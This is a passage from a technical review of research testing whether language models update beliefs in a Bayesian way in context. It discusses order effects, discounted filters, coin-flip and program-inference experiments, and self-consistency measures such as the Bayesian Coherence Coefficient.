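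Falck and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis of Bayesian in-context learning is false. Their evidence supports this well if the hypothesis means exact agreement, but they concede that a pretrained model could only ever approximate Bayesian learning. On coin flips, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason, and the squared odds in the earlier table show that sharpened outputs alone can cause drift. Part of the deviation the test detected may therefore come from post-training rather than from how the models update on evidence.

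### Evidence close to the question counts for more

A more direct test keeps the evidence the same and changes its order. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, ran this test on classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Some prompts began with N correctly labelled examples and continued with N whose labels were swapped. Others put the swapped examples first or alternated between the two kinds. After 2N examples, every prompt contained N of each kind, so a learner that ignored order should have made the same predictions in each case.

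The Llama and Falcon models did not pass this test. Across almost all tasks and models, predictions differed significantly between the three arrangements and leaned towards whichever labelling was closer to the question. Discounting older evidence in this way is incompatible with exchangeability.

The models may not have been wrong to do so. With ten examples of each kind, random shuffling would produce a clean split into two blocks only about once in 92,000 tries. A Bayesian who thought that the labelling rule might change would take the split as strong evidence that it had, and would follow the newer rule. The experiment shows that the models do not treat the examples as an unordered set, but with these prompts the models had good reason to use the order.

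Kossen and colleagues found another departure from Bayesian inference that the order of the examples cannot explain. When they swapped all the labels in the prompt, the models learned the new rule well enough to beat guessing, but remained less certain than with normal labels. This gap levelled off instead of closing as the prompt approached its maximum length. A Bayesian with a strong prior in favour of the normal labels would learn slowly, but would normally keep gaining confidence as the swapped examples accumulated.

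### Averaging over orderings

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, reply that order effects are a by-product of the transformer's design. Attention alone ignores token order, so engineers add positional encodings, which mark each token's position. These encodings let the network respond to order even when order is irrelevant. The researchers argue that the network's predictions can still be close to Bayesian on average over all orderings.

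To isolate the cause, they trained small transformers on coin flips with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. Without an encoding, reordering 20 past flips had essentially no effect on the prediction. With an encoding, reordering made the predictions vary with a standard deviation of at most 0.002. In GPT-4o-mini, the standard deviation was about 0.10 after 20 symbols and 0.05 after 200. Positional encodings make order effects possible, but an effect about fifty times larger must depend on what the model has learned, most likely from ordinary text, where order usually matters.

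The small transformers also show that a model can ignore the order of past flips when it predicts the next one and still not be exchangeable. Chlon and colleagues compared the transformers' log loss on sequences of 200 flips with that of a Bayesian reference, whose total loss is the same for every ordering. Averaged over orderings, the transformers' loss was only about 0.002 bits per flip higher than the reference's, but in the worst orderings it was 0.005 to 0.010 bits higher. For the network without positional encodings, loss in the worst orderings was 0.008 bits higher, a larger gap than for three of the four networks with encodings. Its next prediction did not depend on the order of past flips, but the probability it assigned to a whole sequence still depended on the order of the flips in it, as is also true of the Bayesian with squared odds.

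The theory has changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 version put the martingale violation after n flips at the order of log n / n. A revision replaced this with an upper bound on a related gap between orderings:

gap ≤ Lσ / (2√(n − 1))

Here σ is the spread of the positional encodings, and L measures how sensitive the model's output is to them. Four times as much data roughly halves the bound if L stays fixed. Chlon and colleagues do not offer the bound as a prediction for large models. GPT-4o-mini's order effect halved with ten times as much data, whereas a 1/√n law would have reduced it to about a third.

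The 2025 version also gives an upper bound on the order of 1/√n for the extra loss per flip, averaged over orderings. An exact Bayesian's extra loss is much smaller, about log n / n, so a learner could meet the bound while learning considerably more slowly than a Bayesian.

A later identity in the same work is more useful, because it states exactly what averaging can repair. Let b be the correct Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction for ordering g, and q̄ the average of q_g over orderings. Then

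average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J is never negative and measures the disagreement between orderings. Averaging removes J and leaves the other term untouched. Suppose that b is 0.741 and two orderings give 0.65 and 0.83. Their average is 0.74, so averaging removes practically all of the error. If the two orderings give 0.85 and 0.95, the average is 0.90, and the mean divergence falls only from 0.141 to 0.102 nats. The model is overconfident in both orderings, and no amount of shuffling will correct that.

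This reply does not support the Bayesian reading of a single ordering. A user who sends one prompt gets q_g, not q̄, and two orderings that give different answers cannot both match an order-independent posterior. Another of Chlon and colleagues' inequalities gives a minimum error that can be computed without knowing the prior. For a prediction with two outcomes, the average KL divergence from any order-independent Bayesian is at least the variance of the prediction across orderings. GPT-4o-mini's variance after 20 symbols was 0.010, so its average error was at least 0.010 nats. In the two-coin example, that is about the error from being certain after three heads that the coin is biased.

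On practical tasks, the benefit of averaging predictions across orderings ranges from negligible to substantial. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, averaging raised accuracy from 69.8% to 70.1% and barely lowered the log loss. In a task that required judging answers against passages of evidence, it lowered the log loss by 0.104 nats for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaging can never make the mean log loss worse, so only the size of the reduction is informative. The method needs a separate model call for each ordering, and it makes sense only where order is irrelevant, as it is for retrieved documents but not for the steps of a route.

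### When a model reads its own answers

*From Drift to Coherence* applies the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, a more typical use of a language model than coin flips or random numbers. The researchers tell the model to answer a question repeatedly, and they add each answer to the prompt before it gives the next. Because there are only a few options, they can read the exact probability of each from the network at every step. The earlier answers come from the model itself and add no new information about the question, so the probability of each option, averaged over many runs, should stay constant.

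On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted markedly over the first five or so answers and then settled. The researchers suggest that a longer list of past answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. The model keeps varying its answers if the list is varied and repeats the same answer if the list is uniform.

Two methods shortened the unstable phase. One was to ask the plain question several times in separate calls and put the answers in the prompt as seeds. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Both reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and combining them worked best. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about how models naturally update, because the training objective directly rewards the property the test measures.

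Stable answer frequencies were not always accurate. Without seeds, the frequencies settled in the long run but gave only 50% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, against 78% for asking the question directly. Five seeds restored accuracy to 78%, but the calibration error was 0.197, worse than the 0.107 for the direct question. Adding fine-tuning to the seeds lowered the calibration error to 0.067, with 77% accuracy.

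A model that reasons before answering also conditions on its own text. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether such reasoning moves beliefs in a predictable direction. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, worked through forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit debate forum and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the belief expressed at each step between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted the line

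change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The martingale property requires M to be zero. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum questions. At 0.103, beliefs that start at 0.3 and 0.8 move apart by about 0.05 per step. Asking the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

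Random errors in the judge's ratings cannot explain these results, because noise in the starting belief pushes M down, but a systematic error could. If the judge treats the firmer wording near the end of an argument as greater confidence, M will be positive even when the underlying probability has not moved. Ratings from other models and two human raters broadly matched GPT-4o's, but they might have the same bias.

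The score did track accuracy on the forecasting questions. Setups with M near zero did slightly better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, while those with M near 0.04 did worse than that forecaster.

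## How close do models come when the correct posterior is known?

The most direct test of Bayesian updating compares a model's predictions with the correct posterior. Coins are the usual choice because the correct answer is simple. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after k heads in n flips the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

A model can make a wrong prediction because it starts from the wrong prior, gives the evidence the wrong weight or loses information from older observations. It can also compute the right posterior but give an answer that doesn't match it, which is a read-out error. The table applies each error to the coin from earlier sections, which is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, with even prior odds.

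| Predictor | Probability of heads after three heads | After 30 flips with 24 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Bayesian | 0.741 | 0.799 |
| Wrong prior: starts out 90% sure that the coin is fair | 0.594 | 0.792 |
| Wrong weight: counts each flip as half a flip | 0.701 | 0.784 |
| Forgetting: halves the weight of all earlier evidence at each flip | 0.708 | 0.543 to 0.716, depending on the order |
| Read-out error: always names the likelier side | 1 | 1 |

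More data nearly removes the error from a wrong prior and shrinks the error from a wrong weight, but it does not correct forgetting or a read-out error. A large error after 100 flips is therefore unlikely to come from the prior alone.

### Skewed priors and stated biases

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails", using prompts worded 50 ways, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no earlier flips.

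When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. Showing flip results in the prompt had more effect than stating the rate. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips brought it closer still, although a gap remained after 100. Size made little difference among the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest was often slightly worse at learning from the flips.

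Gupta and colleagues conclude that evidence in the prompt outweighs an explicit statement of the bias. According to *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this result depends partly on which of the model's outputs is measured. They compared the probability of heads as the next token with the model's answer when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 64 flips strongly affected the next-token probability (slope 0.74, where 1 would mean that it followed the list exactly), while a rate reported by a source had almost no effect on it (slope 0.01). The expected count followed the reported rate closely but barely responded to the list (slope 0.02). Gupta and colleagues measured only next-token probabilities, so they could not have seen that a stated rate affects other answers.

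They also attribute most of the models' error to bad priors and describe the updates as broadly Bayesian. The evidence for skewed priors is good, but a prior cannot easily explain a large error after 100 flips. Suppose a model starts with a 70% chance of heads, held as firmly as if it had already seen ten flips, and the coin lands heads 20% of the time. After 100 flips with 20 heads, its prediction should be 27/110, or 0.245, which is within 0.05 of the true rate. A much larger error would require a very firm prior or a fault in the updating, and the paper's analysis of longer sequences suggests forgetting.

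### Forgetting and the discounted filter

In that analysis, the coin changed halfway. The first 50 flips had a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 had a 25% chance. Gupta and colleagues compared the models' running predictions with a Bayesian filter that shrinks its old counts before adding each new flip:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads

tails count ← γ × tails count + 1 if the flip is tails

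The predicted probability of heads is the heads count divided by the total. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. Each flip loses a further factor of γ with every flip that follows it, so the total weight of a long record approaches

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 this sum is 10, so the filter has an effective memory of about ten observations, however long the record is. A flip ten places before the newest counts as 0.35 of a flip, and one 50 places before the newest counts as 0.005.

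Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, use a more general form that works for any set of hypotheses:

new belief in θ ∝ p(y | θ) × (old belief in θ)^γ

In the two-coin example, each head multiplies the odds of the biased coin by 1.6. With γ = 0.9, even an endless run of heads cannot raise the odds above 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. The belief therefore never exceeds 0.991, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's would approach 1.

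Gupta and colleagues fitted γ separately for each model. The last column gives the effective memory, 1/(1 − γ).

| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory (flips) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

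Half of these models behave as if their memory held two flips or fewer, although the paper describes the discount as slight. Instruction tuning shortened this memory in Gemma and Llama and lengthened it in Mistral.

Zhang and colleagues found forgetting with other kinds of data. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction tuning. One task used a loaded die whose favoured face changed after 50 rolls. The other used numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean jumped from 2 to −2 after 50 draws. For each model and task, they chose the γ that minimised the total KL divergence between the model's predictions and the filter's. This γ was below 1 in every case, and lower for the instruction-tuned models.

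They also divided the error into two parts: the model's divergence from its best-fitting filter, and that filter's divergence from the true distribution. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total, and they conclude that the updating itself is sound. This small share shows that the filter describes the models' behaviour well. But even a perfect Bayesian differs from the true distribution until it has learned how the die is loaded, so some of the remaining error is unavoidable. The division also treats forgetting as part of the filter rather than as an updating error.

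The two studies have conflicting results on whether attention explains any of this. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention a model paid to a block of flips and the quality of its estimate (0.02 and −0.03 for the two kinds of block). Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past rolls and divergence from the filter in Llama-3.1-8B on the die task. The studies used different measures, and Zhang and colleagues' correlation could arise simply because both quantities change as a sequence gets longer.

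### When forgetting is rational

Old observations mislead when the process that produced them has changed. The chance of heads for Gupta and colleagues' coin drops from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. After another 25 flips, a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin and weights all 75 flips equally will predict heads with a probability of about 0.58 on average. A filter with γ = 0.9, which gives older flips less weight, will predict about 0.29, much closer to the true 0.25.

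If the coin never changes, the same filter is needlessly noisy. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the filter's predictions fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.10, however many flips it sees. With full memory, the standard deviation is about 0.04 after 100 flips and continues to fall. The best γ therefore depends on how often the coin changes. No constant γ is ideal for rare, sudden changes, because a good learner would keep all its evidence until a change looked likely and then discard most of it.

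So a fitted γ below 1 is not in itself an error when the data contains a real change. Li and colleagues ran a clearer test by telling the models that the coin's probability was fixed. After 64 flips, Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions still reflected only 17 flips' worth of evidence, hardly more than after 32 flips. This levelling off resembles the effect of a limited memory.

Other results from the same experiments do not fit a discounted filter. In a version where Llama-3.1-8B counted 64 flips as 14.4, Li and colleagues hid parts of the record from all later positions in the network. Hiding the first 16 flips made no clear difference, but hiding the first 32 lowered the count to 10.6. Flips more than 30 places back therefore affected the count, although a filter with γ near 0.9 would almost ignore them. Sixteen new flips changed the prediction when they were on a separate line, but had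 no effect on Llama-3.1-8B when they were added to the end of the original line. A discounted filter would have given them the most weight in either place.

### How much weight old evidence gets

To measure the weight of a belief, Li and colleagues ask how many new observations it is worth. Someone who has seen one head in two flips and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both give heads a probability of 0.5, but a new flip should change the first person's prediction much more. The researchers therefore added m new flips to an existing record and fitted

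prediction = c + a × (share of heads in old flips) + S × (share of heads in new flips)

The weight of the old record is w = m × a/S. A Bayesian with a flat prior who has seen 64 old flips and 16 new ones has m = 16, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64, the actual number of old flips.

The prompts presented the old evidence either as a list of flips or as a summary of its counts, and called for either a percentage or an expected number of heads. The table shows how many flips the 64 old flips counted for in the answers.

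| Models | Listed flips | Summary of counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, 8 to 397 billion parameters, without reasoning | 20–53 | 9–151 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 67–72 | 39–49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reasoning off | 58–59 | 59–64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest reasoning setting | 66 | 66 |

When the open models gave the listed flips too little weight, they overreacted to new ones. The largest open models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The error for summaries could go in either direction, so no single correction would fix it. Three of the open models also answered after reasoning in writing, and they then weighted the 64 flips as if there were 58 to 67, whether the flips were listed or summarized. They usually wrote down the old and new counts and added them, and a counting mistake generally carried over into the answer.

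This is the most direct evidence of wrong weighting, because the prompt made it clear that every flip should count equally. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found another kind of discounting. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would match the persona. They fitted the formula

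log odds of a matching answer = b + kN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds and k is the strength of the evidence. If α is zero, every example adds the same amount, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples of equal strength. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence.

The formula explains why behaviour can change abruptly while evidence accumulates smoothly. With b = −5, k = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of a matching answer is 0.27 after 16 examples, 0.50 after 25 and 0.73 after 36. Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which they treat as changing the prior. Within a moderate range, the log odds shifted in proportion to the vector's strength.

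Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Its predictions of how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. A Bayesian formula can therefore predict average behaviour well, but this doesn't show that the model's posterior is correct, because the researchers estimated the prior and the strength of the evidence from the model's own answers, not from an external standard. The formula's discount depends on the number of examples, not their age, so it isn't forgetting. It may even be justified, because a persona's answers partly repeat each other and a Bayesian should give less weight to redundant evidence.

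### Overconfidence or a read-out error?

Larger models can appear to react too strongly to coin flips. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The models receive evidence over the course of a conversation in three tasks: estimating a coin's bias, inferring a film viewer's tastes to predict a rating, and judging cases described by people with different communication styles.

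In the coin task, each model saw 100 flips from a coin with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. Larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' estimates often moved towards 0 or 1, far beyond the correct posterior. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as small models updating too little and large ones updating too much.

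The wording of the prompt may also explain the large models' results. The researchers told the models to predict the next flip and answer with a letter, then used the probability of the letter for heads as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. Wagner and Abend's argument implies that a large model could have estimated the bias accurately and still put nearly all its probability on the letter for the more likely side. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt included the running totals of heads and tails.

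The error also depended on how the flips were divided among messages, especially for small models, even though the flips and the correct posterior stayed the same. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 0.264 with one flip per message, 0.153 with ten per message, and 0.182 with all 100 in a single message.

### Better inference without better prediction

The film task tests a model's inference and prediction separately. Samanta and colleagues used real film ratings to define four types of viewer, then generated 50 ratings from one of them. The model had to identify the viewer's type and predict their rating of another film. The prompt replaced film titles and genres with neutral labels so that the model could not rely on what it knew about the films.

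The table gives the total variation distance between each model's distribution and the correct one, where 0 means the two distributions are identical and 1 means they do not overlap.

| Model | Error in viewer type | Error in predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.558 | 0.498 |
| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.514 | 0.565 |
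| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |
| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |

The largest models were best at inferring the type, though their inferences were still far from the correct posterior. However, they were among the worst at predicting the distribution of ratings. Telling a model which type it had found most likely modestly improved some models' predictions, which suggests that these models had not fully used what they had inferred.

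The design makes the gap look worse than it is. The correct posterior used each type's full distribution of ratings for every film, but the prompt gave only average ratings for the 50 films already seen and no average for the film to be predicted. The models therefore could not have computed the correct rating distribution, even if they had known the type for certain. The missing information doesn't explain why larger models did worse than smaller ones with the same prompt. The larger models may have concentrated probability on the most likely rating, as they may have done with the coin.

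The remaining task has no computable posterior, so Samanta and colleagues compared the models' answers with known labels on two sets of 100 cases. In the medical set, simulated patients exaggerated, played down or accurately described their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, but their errors in judging urgency barely fell as patients reported more symptoms. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models classed between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. The other set used Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Models were less likely to blame a post's author when talking with a simulation of that person than when reading the same facts.

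### A posterior over programs

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) computes an exact posterior over a much larger set of hypotheses, all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language. The prior favours short programs. In one task, a model sees a hidden program's inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. In another, it predicts a program's output one symbol at a time.

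The researchers tested 105 versions and configurations of language models. The best answered 92% of the input-output questions correctly after eight examples. The models' probabilities were much less accurate than their answers. On a scale where the exact posterior scores 1 and a uniform guess over the possible symbols scores 0.5, 45 of the 46 models with readable probabilities scored worse than the uniform guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of questions correctly but scored 0.33.

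Part of this gap comes from the prior, because the prompt never mentioned the programming language or the preference for short programs. A model with a different prior could update perfectly and still score badly. Read-out also contributes, since much of the error in the symbol task concerned when the output would end. At the first position, where ending was impossible, the median model still gave it a probability of 0.44, perhaps from a habit learned from chat formats. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs were still worse than a uniform guess.

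The way answers changed as examples arrived is better evidence of faulty updating. The examples contain no noise, so each one can only eliminate wrong programs, and the posterior probability of the true program never falls, whatever the prior. A Bayesian can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one while a wrong program remains more probable than the true one. The exact posterior's top answer went from right to wrong 46 times and from wrong to right 406 times. All 46 losses came at the first or second example, and the answer was right again by the eighth. The language models' answers went from right to wrong 6,545 times and from wrong to right 13,702 times, and 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer. Some of these reversals could be random variation between calls. However, 41% of the wrong answers were exact copies of an output shown in the examples,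 and that share rose to 70% by the eighth example.

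## Are a model's updates consistent with its own stated prior and likelihoods?

Experimenters can test whether a model's updates are self-consistent even when nobody knows the correct prior or likelihoods, as with a diagnosis or a share price forecast. They can't compute the correct posterior for these questions, as they could for coin flips or tiny programs. Instead, they ask the model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis and, with the evidence in the prompt, for its posterior. They then check whether the posterior follows from the other two by Bayes' rule.

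### Updates in log odds

The test is simplest for two hypotheses at a time. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log [p(θ₁ | h) / p(θ₂ | h)] = log [p(θ₁) / p(θ₂)] + log [p(h | θ₁) / p(h | θ₂)]

The last term, the log likelihood ratio, is how far the evidence should move the log odds. Without the denominator, the calculation doesn't require a list of every possible hypothesis.

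Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to a patient having a disease, and assigns a positive test a probability of 0.8 if the patient is ill and 0.2 if not. The prior log odds are log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and a positive test should add log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The result is −0.81, a probability of 31%. If the model instead gives 20% after the positive test, its log odds have risen by only 0.81. This update is in the right direction, but is only 58% of the size implied by the model's own likelihoods.

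### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, applies this comparison to thousands of updates. GPT-4o wrote the dataset, which has ten categories, such as novelists. Each category has at least five classes (for example, William Shakespeare and Jane Austen), 20 pieces of evidence and three opening lines for a conversation.

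The prior for Austen is the probability that a model gives to "Jane Austen" after an opening line and "My favourite author is". The posterior is the same probability when "I prefer reading social observers" comes before "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after a text that names Austen as the favourite author and ends with "I prefer reading". The same measurements for Shakespeare give an expected update (the log likelihood ratio between the two authors) and an observed update (the change in their log odds). The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over 6,460 such combinations.

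Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, all without instruction tuning. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family. The gradient is the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates, and the last column is the share of updates that went in the expected direction.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
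| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74% and 76% |

The BCC rose with model size within every family, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. It also rose with scores on all six capability benchmarks, and the relationship was statistically significant for four of them. Training the Pythia models for longer did not significantly improve it. Even in the best model, about a quarter of the updates were in the wrong direction.

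### What a correlation misses

Correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. It would be the same for three models that always move by half the expected amount, the exact amount, or twice the amount. The last column shows each model's belief after it starts at 50% and sees evidence that should add 2 to the log odds.

| Observed update | BCC | Gradient | Belief after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
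| Half the expected update | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Equal to the expected update | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Twice the expected update | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |

All three get a perfect BCC, but only one follows Bayes' rule. The gradient distinguishes them, and it was below 0.5 for every model in the first table of Imran and colleagues' results. If those gradients are taken at face value, the models update less than half as much as their own likelihoods require.

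The true shortfall is probably smaller than the gradient implies. A least-squares gradient equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. For the larger Llama model, that ratio is 0.457 divided by 0.739, or 0.62, so its observed updates varied about 62% as much as the expected ones. The rest of the gap comes from scatter. Some of that scatter is probably noise in the likelihoods, because the probability of the exact words "social observers" depends on phrasing as well as meaning. Such noise flattens the line even if the model updates fully on the meaning. Imran and colleagues also link the low gradients to the evidence phrases being much less probable than the class names.

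A measure based on errors has the opposite weakness, because it can penalise a model for making larger updates. A model that moves by 3 when it should move by 4 has an error of 1, while one that moves by 0.1 when it should move by 0.4 has an error of only 0.3, even though the first model's update is proportionally much closer. A 2023 study found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, but Imran and colleagues suspect that the study's error-based score penalised the more confident model.

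Consistency can also change during a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the BCC to games, computing the expected updates from a likelihood model of what the language model observes. In early rounds, beliefs recovered from inside the network followed the expected updates much better than the model's stated beliefs did. The match worsened as the games went on.

People's updates are also inconsistent with their own stated priors and likelihoods. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and human participants gave priors, likelihoods and posteriors about men and women. Both models' posteriors were consistently slightly lower than their own priors and likelihoods implied. People's errors were more widely spread, and their posteriors were too low for men and too high for women.

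### The information processing gap

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that does reflect the size of an update. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method multiplies a model's own prior by its own likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, then takes the KL divergence between the result and the model's posterior.

Chen and colleagues call the deviation from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. The underlying idea goes back to the statistician Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 treated any method of updating as a rule that turns input information (the prior and likelihood) into output information (the new belief and the overall probability of the data). For a new belief q, the difference between output and input is

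Σ q(θ) [log q(θ) + log p(h)] − Σ q(θ) [log p(θ) + log p(h | θ)] = KL(q ‖ posterior)

The difference is zero only when q is the Bayesian posterior. For the patient above, the model reports 20% where its stated prior and likelihoods imply 31%, so the difference is about 0.03 nats. A model that always updated half as far as it should would have a perfect BCC but a positive difference.

*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that Zellner's quantity measures agreement with the prior and likelihood rather than closeness to the truth, so a small gap does not imply an accurate belief. The quantity also depends on Zellner's particular way of measuring information.

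Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than applying Bayes' rule exactly to the model's own numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified, meaning the numbers used in Bayes' rule are wrong.

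An inconsistent update can be more accurate than a consistent one. Suppose the prior odds of a disease are 1 to 100 and the patient has five symptoms. Each symptom actually multiplies the odds by 3, but the model's stated likelihoods imply a factor of 10.

| Method | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the correct factor, 3 | 2.4 to 1 | 0.71 |
| Bayes' rule with the model's factor, 10 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
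| Heuristic that gives each symptom half its stated weight | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |

The heuristic violates Bayes' rule but gets close to the right answer. The same can happen when each stated likelihood is correct by itself but the symptoms overlap, because multiplying the likelihoods then counts shared information more than once. It can also happen when the model has information that its stated likelihoods leave out, which an in-context update could use but a calculation from the stated numbers could not. In all three cases, forcing the model to obey Bayes' rule would make its beliefs less accurate until its likelihoods improved.

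### An explicit update that is only an average

An update labeled "Bayesian" can also rely on a questionable likelihood. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for surprising hypotheses in datasets. It asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true (30 times for GPT-4o), runs an experiment, and asks again with the results in the prompt. Suppose 29 of the 30 answers are "true" before the experiment and 15 of the 30 are "true" after it. The model's in-context belief has fallen from 0.97 to 0.50, but the system's explicit update gives a smaller drop, to 0.73.

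At first sight, the model seems to have overreacted to the results. But the explicit update never asks how probable the results are under each hypothesis. It pools the answers from before and after the experiment:

belief = (1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) / (2 + all answers)

With equal numbers of answers, this is roughly the average of the two beliefs. The formula treats the later answers as independent new data, but they already combine the model's prior knowledge with the results, so pooling them with the earlier answers counts that knowledge twice. The formula's output also depends on how many times the system asks. With 30 answers before the experiment and 90 after, the same two beliefs would give about 0.61, although the experiment would be no more informative.

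A proper self-consistency test would ask the model for the likelihoods, because without their ratio we can't tell which of the two procedures is closer to Bayes' rule. The drop to 0.50 is right if the results are 29 times more probable when the hypothesis is false than when it is true, while a drop to 0.73 is right if they are about 11 times more probable.

### Two orders, two joint distributions

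All these tests compare text in which the hypothesis comes before the evidence with text in which it comes after. Choudhury and colleagues call these the prior–likelihood pairing and the data–estimation pairing. With x for the question and y for the answer, they write the mismatch between the two orders as

p_LLM(θ) p_LLM(y; [θ, x]) ≠ p_LLM(y; x) p_LLM(θ; [x, y])

In an invented example, a model chooses between a penguin and an eagle and answers the question "Does it swim?". When it chooses the animal first, it picks the penguin 30% of the time, then answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9 for the penguin and 0.1 for the eagle. When it answers the question first, it says "yes" half the time, then picks the penguin with a probability of 0.6 after a "yes" and 0.1 after a "no".

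| Combination | Animal first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin, yes | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Penguin, no | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Eagle, yes | 0.07 | 0.20 |
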